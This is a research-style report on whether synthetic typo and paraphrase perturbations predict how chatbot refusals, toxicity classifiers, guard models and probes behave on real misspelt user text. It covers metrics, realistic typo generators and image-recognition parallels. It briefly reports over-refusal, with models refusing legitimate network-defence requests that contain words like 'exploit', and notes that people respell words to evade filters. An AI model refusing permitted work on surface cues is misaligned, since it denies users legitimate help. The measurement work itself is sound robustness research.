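# Do synthetic perturbation tests predict how AI safety systems behave on real user text?

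## What do perturbation tests measure, and what would it mean for them to predict?

A perturbation test measures how much a system's decisions change when the form of a text changes but its meaning does not. The tester takes a sentence with a known right answer, swaps two letters or rewrites it in slang, and runs the system on both versions. Researchers in language processing have long tested translation and question-answering systems this way. Developers of AI safety systems, such as the software that stops a chatbot from helping with a crime or removes abuse from a website, now do the same for good reason. People's writing differs from benchmark text in its misspellings, abbreviations, slang, and dialect.

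A program generates most of the altered texts in these tests, and its edits are called *synthetic perturbations*. *Natural variation* is the misspellings, slang, dialect and informal style found in text that people wrote for their own purposes. A system that handles synthetic perturbations well may not handle natural variation well, and the only way to find out is to compare its results on both.

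### The systems and their two errors

Four kinds of safety system matter here. A chat model answers most prompts and *refuses* some, meaning it declines to do what they ask. A toxicity classifier scores how abusive a comment is. A *guard model* is a separate model that labels a chat model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A *probe* is a simple, much smaller classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt, to estimate whether the prompt is harmful.

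An AI safety system can miss harm or raise a false alarm, and a typo can push it toward either error. False alarms are easy to neglect because they don't obviously hurt anyone, but they are fairly common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer networks, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such words. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting refusals of safe requests separately from compliance with unsafe ones.

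### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether typos weaken a chat model's refusals. She starts with a harmful prompt, "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?", and a harmless one, "How do I replace the lock on my own door?" A program swaps two letters in each, turning "lock" into "lcok". The model should refuse both versions of the harmful prompt and answer both versions of the harmless one, because the typo doesn't change what the user wants to do.

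One pair of prompts proves little, so she repeats the exercise with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. On the clean versions the model refuses 180 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones. That makes 370 right decisions out of 400, or 92.5%. On the altered versions it refuses 170 harmful prompts and 6 harmless ones, which makes 364 right decisions, or 91%. The usual robustness score is the difference, here 1.5 percentage points. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, give the general form:

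loss = e(m, clean texts) − e(m, altered texts)

Here m is the system and e is whatever measure of success suits the task. Developers who try several perturbations often average the losses into a single number.

Perturbation tests alter text with simple rules. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) defines fourteen of them. Half insert, delete or double a letter, or make a similar change to characters, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("Prime Monister"). The rest drop, repeat or reorder words, or replace them with synonyms. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 90.4 out of 100 at sorting unaltered questions by type. Letter insertions cut its score to 77.4, and misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common errors cut it to 58.4. The loss from typos therefore depends on which rule is applied and how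 heavily.

### Thresholds, detection rates and AUC

Unlike a chat model, which returns a reply, a classifier or probe returns a score, for example between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so developers often set the false alarm rate first. The *detection rate at 1% false alarms* is the share of harmful inputs that the system catches when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

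Suppose a safety system scores 1,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.80, it flags 10 of the harmless messages and 95 of the harmful ones, so its detection rate is 95%. If typos then lower the scores of ten harmful messages from 0.85 to 0.75 and change no other scores, the detection rate falls to 85%.

The same ten messages that lower the previous measure by ten points barely change another common measure, AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The example contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless message. If 15 harmless messages score between 0.75 and 0.85, each of the ten harmful messages whose scores fell now scores below 15 harmless messages it used to outscore. That reverses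 150 pairs, so AUC drops by 0.0015.

How much detection a probe loses under perturbation depends on the threshold, so a reported loss means little unless the tester states the threshold. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a probe on prompts with a bundle of ordinary typing slips, about three edits each. AUC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925. Detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only from 99.5% to 96.7% at a 5% rate.

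Sometimes a perturbation hurts performance only because the threshold is now set too high. If it lowers the scores of harmful and harmless texts alike by 0.1, the texts keep the same order, and lowering the threshold by 0.1 restores the original performance. If it lowers only the scores of harmful texts, no threshold will restore that performance. David and colleagues found that resetting the threshold could not restore their probe's performance to its level on unperturbed text.

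The same distinction applies to refusals, even though a chat model shows no score. A model may become more likely to refuse requests of every kind, or it may get worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates these two changes using signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception. It reports that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, mostly affect the overall tendency to refuse. Separating the two changes requires a test that includes harmless prompts. SORRY-Bench, a popular refusal benchmark, consists of 440 unsafe requests, so it can't separate them on its own.

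### Three things a test might predict

Calling a perturbation test predictive could mean any of three things. It could mean that the test predicts the size of the loss, so a system that loses 5 points to synthetic typos will lose about 5 points on real misspelt text. It could mean that the test predicts how systems rank, so the system that loses least in the test will also lose least in use, even if the amounts differ. Or it could mean that the test predicts which sorts of prompt will go wrong, and whether the errors will be missed harm or false alarms.

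Perturbation tests need to predict different things for different users. A company choosing between two guard models needs only their ranking. A moderation team estimating how much abuse a model will miss needs the size of the effect. Engineers repairing a system need to know what fails and in which direction.

One of these claims can also be true while another is false. Here are the losses, in percentage points, of four invented systems on synthetic typos and on natural text in two imagined scenarios.

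| System | Synthetic loss | Natural loss, world 1 | Natural loss, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 24 | 4 |

In world 1 the test ranks the systems correctly but underestimates their losses, since every system loses two to three times as much on natural text as on synthetic typos. In world 2 the test predicts the average loss exactly, at 5.75 points on both synthetic and natural text, but it gets the ranking wrong. A company that chose system A for its robustness on the test would have the second worst of the four systems on natural text.

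The standard measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. In world 1 every d is zero, so ρ = 1. In world 2 each system moves by two places, Σd² is 16, and ρ = 1 − 96/60 = −0.6.

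A ρ of 1 is not conclusive when only four systems are compared. Four systems can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will agree perfectly one time in 24. They will reach a ρ of 0.8 or more, which allows for one swap between neighbours, one time in six. With eight systems, the chance of a perfect match falls to 1 in 40,320. Many safety experiments compare about four models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that the most consistent of four models also refused least, but warned that four models cannot support a general relationship.

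Ranking systems by how much their scores drop under perturbation is not the same as ranking them by their scores after perturbation. In Moradi and Samwald's question-sorting task, an older model called ELMo had the lowest clean score of four models (84.8) but the highest score after letter insertions (80.4). More often, systems that score well on clean text also score well on perturbed text, so ranking them by perturbed score may largely repeat the clean ranking. Image-recognition researchers correct for this with *effective robustness*, the accuracy a system keeps beyond what would be expected from its clean score.

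### How a small average can cover many changed decisions

In the example of the developer and her locks, the model lost only 1.5 points. If she compared the decisions prompt by prompt, she would find that the model stopped refusing 16 harmful prompts and started refusing 6 others. It also stopped refusing 7 harmless prompts and started refusing 3 others. That makes 32 *flips*, or changes of decision between the clean and altered versions of the same text. The decision changed on 8% of the prompts, but most of the changes cancelled out in the total. Sperduti and Moreo describe a measure that avoids this cancelling, the share of pairs on which the system's output stays the same. Here it is 92%.

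The flips can also be used to estimate the uncertainty in the 1.5-point loss. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of prompts, which here is √32/400, or 1.4 points. The loss is therefore about as large as its standard error. A second system with a loss of 3 points could easily change places with this one in a repeat of the test, so a ranking of the two would be unreliable.

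*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found the same near-balance between improvements and failures in compressed language models. Accuracy moved by 0–2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The paper's explanation is that a small disturbance changes answers to which the model gave only slightly more probability than the alternatives. Those answers are wrong more often than the rest, so wrong answers change at a higher rate than right ones, and enough of them become right to nearly offset the right answers that become wrong. Refusals plausibly work in a similar way, with flips concentrated among requests that the model nearly refused or nearly answered.

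Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gives an example with real refusals. Five small open models each received the same 300 harmful requests, once plainly and once inside a question with emojis. Harmful replies fell from 343 out of 1,500 for the plain requests to 304 for the emoji versions. This net drop combined 65 replies that changed from harmful to safe with 26 that became harmful. Harmful replies fell from 70 to 8 across four of the models but rose from 273 to 296 for Mistral 7B, so the pooled result would predict the wrong direction of change for Mistral.

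Averaging over perturbations causes the same problem. BERT lost an average of 8.8 points across the seven word-level perturbations that Moradi and Samwald tested on question classification, but it lost 1.1 points when a word was repeated and 24.7 when words were replaced with synonyms. Researchers still often report robustness as the change in one overall score. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tests a classifier of harmful Chinese chat on 500 samples under six perturbations. Respelling half of the content words in Latin letters lowered the classifier's F1, a score that combines missed harm and false alarms, by 0.0014. The classifier could have changed almost none of its decisions, or it could have changed dozens whose effects on F1 cancelled out.

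Harmful replies can become less frequent because a model misunderstands the prompts, rather than because it responds safely. When Maddula replaced letters with digits and added emojis, harmful replies dropped to 2.4%. But of the 343 replies that had been harmful on the plain prompts, 242 became misunderstandings and only 67 became safe responses. Mistral, for example, interpreted "573p-by-573p" (step-by-step) as the dimensions of an image. A model better at parsing odd spelling might have complied with the request.

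Chat models sometimes respond differently to an identical prompt, so typos may not cause every flip. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the wording. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one verdict. With the temperature at zero, 5–12% still did over five runs, partly because the automated judge was inconsistent. Five runs offer more chances to disagree than the two in a perturbation test, so these figures overstate the baseline. Still, a developer who has not run her clean prompts twice cannot know how many of her 32 flips the typos caused. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question changed the answers of most closed models about as often as asking the identical question again.

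### Synthetic, human-sourced and natural text

Some perturbations are more realistic than program-generated typos but less realistic than real user messages. A tester can take a misspelling that people really make, such as "florescent", and have a program insert it into a clean question about fluorescent bulbs. Sperduti and Moreo call this "hybrid"; this report calls it a *human-sourced perturbation*. The program inserts the error without the fatigue, hurry or phone keyboard that might cause it in a real message, and leaves the surrounding words free of errors. Some papers call such text natural. Sperduti and Moreo point out that the "natural" misspellings in an influential translation study were of this kind.

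Fully natural text usually has no clean version to compare it with. A *human error corpus*, a collection of real text with its errors, can supply one if editors have corrected each sentence. Otherwise the tester has to compare messy messages with different, tidier ones, which will also differ in topic and author, so part of any "natural loss" may have nothing to do with spelling. Dialect and slang are even harder to compare because they are not errors and often have no single standard version.

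Misspellings also differ in intent. Some people misspell by accident, while others write "goooood" for emphasis or disguise a word so that a filter will miss it. Sperduti and Moreo report evidence that expressive respellings follow patterns that models can partly learn, whereas accidental misspellings are irregular and harder to handle. People who disguise a word target the one the classifier depends on. If a twelve-word message has one telling word, a typo in a random word will hit it one time in twelve, while a person trying to get past the filter will hit it every time. A test built on random typos may therefore simulate accidental misspellings fairly well but evasion poorly.

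### Why developers use synthetic tests anyway

Synthetic tests are easy to run at scale. A program can alter a million prompts overnight, and the tester needs no access to the system's internals. Natural misspellings are sparse in most real text, so collecting them means searching through a lot of it. Sperduti and Moreo knew of only one public collection made for research, about 75,000 Reddit texts for translation. Synthetic tests also let the tester decide how many errors there are and where they fall, and change one thing at a time. Testers don't have this control with real users, but using it makes the tests less realistic. David and colleagues acknowledge that their combination of typing errors does not match any measured population of users.

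The main advantage of synthetic perturbations is that the altered text can keep the original's label. If a prompt is harmful, the version with a typo is harmful too, so nobody has to label it again. Reusing the label is usually safe for single-letter changes but not for word-level changes, which Moradi and Samwald warn can alter the correct label.

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used rules such as swapping in synonyms and paraphrasing to turn harmful prompts into 1,836 new versions, which they gave to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated judges flagged 312 changes from refusal to compliance, but three researchers who read all 312 confirmed only 19.

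The rewrites had looked sound before the test, when 89.3% of a sample of 150 kept the harmful intent. Among the 312 apparent failures, only 28.2% did. The gap is a selection effect. When a rewrite accidentally removes the harm, a well-behaved model answers, and the tester counts the answer as a failure. If about one rewrite in ten is faulty, then 1,836 rewrites and two models give nearly 400 chances for this to happen. The judges also mistook many refusals for compliance. Typos are less likely than paraphrases to change a prompt's intent, but they can. David and colleagues had a language model compare their clean and altered prompts, and it found the same intent in 94.6% of pairs. The other 5.4% could well be over-represented among the apparent failures.

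## How do synthetic errors differ from the errors people make?

Sperduti and Moreo point out that a person could also produce almost any misspelling that a program produces. But people and programs differ in how often they produce each misspelling, which words they alter, and how they spread errors across messages. These differences can determine whether a test result carries over to real use, because a safety system may handle one typo in a long prompt well but five abbreviations in a short one badly.

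### What the generators assume

Most typo generators apply a few simple edits to letters. Peters and Martins use four in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024). A swap turns "people" into "poeple", a drop gives "peple", a duplication gives "peoople", and a neighbouring-key error gives "peiple". They alter between 10% and 100% of the words in each text.

Each edit imitates a real typing mistake, but programs place the edits less realistically. The simplest generators give every word the same chance of an error, although a typist has more chances to slip in a long word. Their errors are also independent, so a typo in one word doesn't make a typo in the next more likely.

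Some generators mix several kinds of error. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) use neighbouring keys, random letters, and a list of more than 13,000 groups of commonly misspelt words. The errors from the list come from people, but the researchers made all three kinds equally likely for variety, not to match what people type.

Synonym replacement rests on a different assumption, that people depart from benchmark wording by swapping one standard word for another. It leaves the spelling, grammar and punctuation as correct as before.

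Testers can also use a language model to rewrite a prompt or play a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives its model a persona that types carelessly, with instructions to transpose letters, omit punctuation, use phonetic shortcuts such as "can u fix ths", and leave its own typos uncorrected. This puts several kinds of variation into one message, as people do, but how often they appear depends on the instructions and on how the model imitates a careless typist.

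Without such instructions, models tend to write too cleanly. *TRACER* (2026) analyses why judges could tell simulated customers from real ones. The simulated messages often lacked typos, fillers and unfinished sentences and gave too much information at once, whereas real customers were terse. So letter-based generators tend to add more errors than people make, while models simulating users tend to make fewer.

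### A keyboard generator, step by step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a more careful generator, MulTypo, from research on how people type. The tester sets a typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. It then picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length:

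P(word i) = √(length of word i) / sum of √(length) over all words

In the sentence "you have to let people decide what they want to do", MulTypo puts the first typo in "people" with probability 11.9% and in "do" with probability 6.9%. A uniform generator would give each of the eleven words 9.1%. Each time MulTypo alters a word, it halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors out.

Next, MulTypo picks a letter, giving the first a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the others evenly spaced between 0.1 and 0.2, because people rarely mistype the start of a word. It then picks an edit. Replacements, deletions and swaps each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertions 15.25%. A replacement must use the key immediately to the left or right on the same row. A swap must involve letters that a touch typist hits with different hands, since these slips often happen when the hands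 mistime their keystrokes. MulTypo skips digits and number words so that a typo doesn't change the answer to a maths problem.

The example sentence above is the corrected version of a tweet from *MultiLexNorm*. *MultiLexNorm*, by van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues, collects social media posts in which annotators replaced each non-standard word with its standard form. Here is the original tweet beside two invented outputs, one from a uniform generator and one that follows MulTypo's rules. Each alters four of the eleven words.

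| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Corrected | you have to let people decide what they want to do |
| Uniform generator | you have to elt people decqde what they want ot doo |
| Keyboard generator | you have to let poeple decude what thry wnt to do |
| Original tweet | u hve to let ppl decide what dey want to do |

Of the four human spellings, MulTypo could easily produce only "hve", by dropping a letter. It can't produce "u" or "dey", because both change the start of the word, and "ppl" would take three separate deletions from "people". The tweeter shortened or respelled very common words that a reader can easily guess, and didn't change "decide".

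A language model may also process these spellings very differently, because it splits text into pieces that are often whole words. Typos break words into more pieces, and the pieces are less familiar. Peters and Martins found that neighbouring-key errors raised the average number of pieces per English word from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. "Ppl" is so common online that it probably appears many times in a model's training data, while "decqde" may never appear. A system could therefore fail on the generator's output but handle the tweet correctly. The reverse could happen if the system was tested and repaired only on typos.

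### Slips, beliefs about spelling, and deliberate respellings

Typing slips account for only some of people's misspellings. *NoiseQA* (2021) filtered 4,518 entries from Wikipedia's list of common English misspellings to keep only the slips. It kept misspellings that a typical keyboard accident could explain, such as "adn" for "and", and dropped those that sound like the correct word, such as "artical". This left 1,742 entries, or 39%. The filter is rough, agreeing with human judgment on 83% of a sample of 100, and the list doesn't show how often people make each error. Still, the result suggests that a keyboard model leaves out many of the misspellings people make.

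Linguists distinguish mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness, from errors, which come from not knowing the correct form. The distinction matters for testing because a writer who believes that "recieve" is correct will probably write it every time, while a mistake may never recur. Sperduti and Moreo note that much of the research on errors concerns people learning a second language.

Some errors leave every word correctly spelled. In *MTNT*, a collection of Reddit comments for testing translation, Michel and Neubig (2018) list "could of" for "could have", the French "tant" for "temps", and a Japanese verb meaning "exclude" written with the character for "peep". The French and Japanese pairs each sound the same. Japanese writers usually type a word's sound and let software convert it into characters, so they can type every letter correctly and still choose the wrong word. *Evaluating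 the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tests for errors of this kind, which typos simulated from neighbouring keys don't cover.

Other respellings are deliberate. Nakwijit and Purver (2022), in *Misspelling Semantics in Thai*, had native speakers label the misspellings in 3,000 sentences from Thai social media. They classed 572 of the 728 distinct misspellings as intentional, and the share was as high as 86.4% when every occurrence was counted. The definition was broad, covering any misspelling that added meaning or emotion, changed the effort of typing, or was not a common spelling mistake. Annotators agreed only moderately. But a separate count in the same study also found few typos. One annotator sorted 2,102 misspellings by pattern, and only 106, or 5%, were typos, while changes to vowels and tones were far more common.

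Deliberate respellings can change what a message means. Nakwijit and Purver suggest that Thai writers sometimes lengthen a vowel to make a rude word less offensive. In English, "suuuuure" can signal sarcasm. Reusing the original text's label for a deliberate respelling is therefore riskier than reusing it for a typo like "decude". A toxicity classifier may be right to give a softened insult a lower score than the plain one.

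Even repeated letters follow different patterns in real text than in synthetic errors. *Hahahaha, Duuuude, Yeeessss!* (Gray, Danforth and Dodds, 2019) studied stretched words in roughly 100 billion tweets. People who stretched "goal" were more likely to add several letters than just one, and the longest versions, at 131 to 140 letters, averaged 3 g's and 57 o's. A program that doubles one random letter would produce "ggoal" as often as "gooal", and would never produce "goooooal". People also make typos while stretching words on purpose. One long "hahaha" with an h out of place appeared 13,894 times, and a stretched "no" sometimes contains an i, the key next to o.

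Abbreviations can take a word further from its standard spelling. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) gives the example of the French "catholique" shortened to "catho", which takes five deletions. A generator that makes one edit per word can't produce this abbreviation, however many words it alters.

### Errors come in clusters

The tweet above has four non-standard words out of eleven, while most tweets have far fewer. An average error rate doesn't show this unevenness. The Thai corpus contains 1,484 misspellings in 3,000 sentences. If they fell independently on sentences of similar length, about 39% of the sentences would contain at least one, but only 32.4% do. The misspellings are therefore more concentrated than they would be by chance, although differences in sentence length could explain part of the gap, since long sentences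 collect more errors.

Errors probably cluster by writer as well. Someone who writes "u" for "you" is likely to use other abbreviations, a learner repeats the same misspellings, and some groups share a style of spelling. For example, Nakwijit and Purver describe the Thai "Skoy language", which uses many high-tone markers and complex characters. However, the Thai counts are by sentence, so they don't show how strong the clustering by writer is.

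When non-standard spellings are concentrated among a few writers, more messages are heavily respelled than when errors occur independently at the same average rate. If each word in a twelve-word message has an independent 7% chance of being non-standard, fewer than 1 message in 100 contains four or more non-standard words. If instead one writer in six respells 42% of words and everyone else writes standard English, the average is still 7%, but about 14 messages in 100 contain four or more. If a guard model fails only on heavily respelled messages, a test with independent errors would almost never show the failure. In use, the failures would all affect the same sixth of users.

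### How many words people misspell

Michel and Neubig used Grammarly to count spelling errors in the English part of MTNT, a dataset of Reddit comments. They found 2.18 errors per 100 words, compared with 0.21 in news text and 0.62 in online news discussions. The rate for Reddit as a whole is probably lower, because they selected noisy comments for MTNT. They kept only comments that contained a word missing from a large collection of cleaner text and to which a language model trained on that text assigned a low probability. They then removed the most extreme cases.

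MultiLexNorm gives higher rates because it counts more kinds of variation, including slang spellings and many abbreviations. Annotators changed 6.90% of words in the English posts and 7.69% in the Spanish ones. Van der Goot and colleagues report 17.96% for German and 8.89% for Croatian, but Peters and Martins give 8.9% for German. The higher German rate is partly due to corrected capital letters, which the English and Spanish rates do not include. The figures also depend on what annotators consider standard.

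Other languages vary even more. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to 17 sets of text, in which the share of words that annotators changed ranges from 4.72% for Thai to 47.47% for Indonesian. A test that alters 10% of words therefore changes more than annotators did in typical English social media, but less than they did in the Indonesian comments. A test that alters 40% changes about six times as many words as annotators did in the English posts, and 18 times as many as Grammarly flagged in MTNT.

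### Where the 40% figure comes from

Papers on typos often repeat the claim that over 40% of user inputs to language models contain errors. The figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to check 500 messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. GPT-4 found typos, grammatical mistakes, or content unrelated to the main question in more than 40% of the messages.

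So the figure is a share of messages, not of words, and it includes messages with no misspelling at all. The difference is large. If a fraction p of words contain errors, and the errors are independent, the share of n-word messages with at least one error is

share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If messages are 20 words long, 40% of them will contain an error when only 2.5% of words do. Altering 10% of words would affect 88% of such messages, and altering 40% would affect practically all of them. The same paper also alters up to 40% of words in its synthetic tests, so the two figures are easy to confuse, but finding errors in 40% of messages doesn't support altering 40% of words.

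Error rates in other real prompts are lower. *WaLLM* (2025) found spelling errors in 9% of free-form queries to a chatbot on WhatsApp. *PromptSet* (2024) estimated that one in eight prompts that programmers wrote for their software contains a typo. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for WildChat, a large public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

Automatic counts like these can be far off. In PromptSet, a spell checker flagged nearly 28,000 errors, but many were names and programming terms. Even after the researchers removed the obvious false alarms, only 33% to 40% of a sample were real errors. Spell checkers also perform poorly on real typos. In *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019), two common ones scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on spelling errors that people corrected in software projects.

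| Text | Share affected | Unit | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 0.2% | words | spelling errors |
| MTNT, English | 2.2% | words | spelling errors |
| MultiLexNorm, English | 6.9% | words | slips, slang spellings, abbreviations |
| WhatsApp chatbot queries | 9% | messages | spelling errors |
| Programmers' prompts | about 12% | prompts | typos |
| ShareGPT | over 40% | messages | typos, grammar, unrelated content |
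| MulTypo tests | 10%, 40%, 70% | words | keyboard slips |
| Peters and Martins's tests | 10% to 100% | words | one type of letter edit at a time |

### Does a more realistic generator change the results?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's typos look human by asking at least 15 people in each of twelve languages to judge 30 sentences. MulTypo had altered half of them, and a simpler generator that makes the same four edits without the keyboard rules had altered the rest. On average, English raters judged 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.79 of the other 15. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

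The human ratings are weaker evidence of MulTypo's realism than they seem. The instructions described natural typos as mistakes people might make on a physical keyboard, and mentioned adjacent keys as an example, so raters were looking for the property that MulTypo adds. They also saw no sentences with real human errors. The experiment shows that MulTypo's typos are more plausible than random ones, but not that they resemble the typos people make.

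Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models, covering three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, before and after training to follow instructions. None of the tasks concerned safety. With typos in 10% of words, the smallest instruction-trained Gemma lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. Larger OLMo models also tended to lose less, but Qwen's losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. Instruction training raised scores on clean text but didn't make models more robust, and neither did putting more solved examples in the prompt.

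The losses depended heavily on the task and language. Qwen's scores at judging whether one sentence follows from another barely changed at a 10% typo rate. Its scores on maths problems fell from about 40 to 27 at a 70% rate. At the 10% rate, Gemma's average score across tasks fell by 11.9% in Russian but rose by 2% in English.

The choice of generator made a large difference on some tasks. When 70% of words had typos, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8 on maths with MulTypo and 12.0 with the simpler generator. In a separate test of Qwen3 4B, results from the two generators differed significantly at every typo rate on maths and reading comprehension, but at none on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A test can therefore exaggerate how much typos lower a model's score, even when its typo rate is realistic.

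Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle MulTypo better because they saw similar human typos in training. That is plausible, but MulTypo also leaves numbers and first letters unchanged. Unless the simpler generator did the same, altered numbers could explain part of the gap in maths, and harder-to-recognise words could explain part of the gap elsewhere.

The same results show a problem with using heavy corruption to estimate the effect of light corruption. Peters and Martins fit a straight line to the loss as the share of altered words rises, and a tester could use such a line to estimate the loss at a realistic rate. But Gemma 3 4B's maths score with MulTypo fell by 11.1 points between the 10% and 40% rates, and only 3.9 between 40% and 70%. A line through the two heavier rates would badly underestimate the effect of the first few typos.

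MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards, while many people write to chatbots on their phones. Touchscreens produce different typos, and autocorrect can turn a typo into a correctly spelled but wrong word. This can remove the one word that made a prompt harmful, or add one that makes it look harmful, and a spell checker would not flag the change.

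## Did synthetic corruptions predict natural shifts in image recognition?

Image-recognition researchers faced the same question earlier, and they had far more systems to compare than the four or five in a typical safety experiment. Their standard benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They could also test models on *corruptions*, synthetic changes such as noise, blur or fake snow, and on several sets of new, unaltered photographs of the same kinds of object. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that models that withstood synthetic changes often did not cope with the new photographs.

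The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions, a version of ImageNet redrawn in other artistic styles, and adversarial attacks, which are very small pixel changes chosen to make the model misclassify the image. The seven natural tests used only unmodified images whose labels people had checked. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 built or trained to be robust (for example, by training on corrupted images), and 30 trained on much more data than usual.

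### Effective robustness, step by step

Effective robustness corrects for the tendency of generally better models to score higher on every test. Taori and colleagues calculate it in three steps. They start by testing the ordinary models on both clean and shifted photographs. They then fit a line that gives the shifted accuracy to expect from any clean accuracy x. The line fits best on log-odds, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), so the expected accuracy β(x) comes from

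logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. Finally, they subtract the expected accuracy from the actual one:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Suppose a shift halves the odds that an ordinary model is right, so w = 1 and b = −ln 2. An ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%, under the shift. At 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Now suppose two new models each lose 10 points, one dropping from 80% to 70% and the other from 90% to 80%. The second still has the higher score, but it is 1.8 points below the line, while the first is 3.3 points above it. Only the first is more robust than expected from its clean accuracy.

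The second model is still right more often on both tests, so the first isn't the better choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much an attempt to make a model robust changes its accuracy on the shifted test. For example, on one video test, models trained against adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the versions based on ResNet-50, a widely used image model, scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50.

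### Why a raw correlation misleads

Researchers usually check whether one test predicts another by calculating Pearson's correlation, r, which measures how closely the plotted scores follow a straight line. It has the same range as Spearman's ρ but uses scores instead of ranks. If the models vary in general ability, r can be high even when the synthetic test is useless for finding robust ones. Here are four invented models, with the scores expected from their clean accuracy in brackets.

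| Model | Clean accuracy | Synthetic test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 36 (33) | 40 (43) |
| Q | 75 | 47 (50) | 63 (60) |
| R | 80 | 60 (57) | 64 (67) |
| S | 90 | 72 (75) | 85 (82) |

The correlation between scores on the two tests is 0.95, and both tests rank the models in the same order. But every model that scores 3 points higher than expected on the synthetic test scores 3 points lower than expected on the natural one, and the correlation between effective robustness on the two tests is −1. A developer who picked R over Q for its effective robustness on the synthetic test would have picked the model with less effective robustness on the natural test.

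### What Taori and colleagues found

Three of the real models had almost the same clean accuracy, so their other scores are easy to compare. ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
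| ResNet-50, trained on heavily distorted images | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 categories | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.1 |

Training on distorted images added almost 17 points on corrupted images but less than one point of effective robustness on the new photographs. The model trained on more categories did much worse on corrupted images but better on the new photographs.

Across all the models that were not ordinary, the correlation between synthetic and natural effective robustness depended heavily on the natural test.

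| Natural test | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of several similar frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst of several similar frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
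| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Performance on corrupted images predicted robustness to natural shifts moderately well on video and hardly at all elsewhere. One plausible reason is that video frames are often blurred and compressed, much like the corrupted photographs. Resistance to blur didn't help with new scenes and backgrounds, probably because they have little to do with blur.

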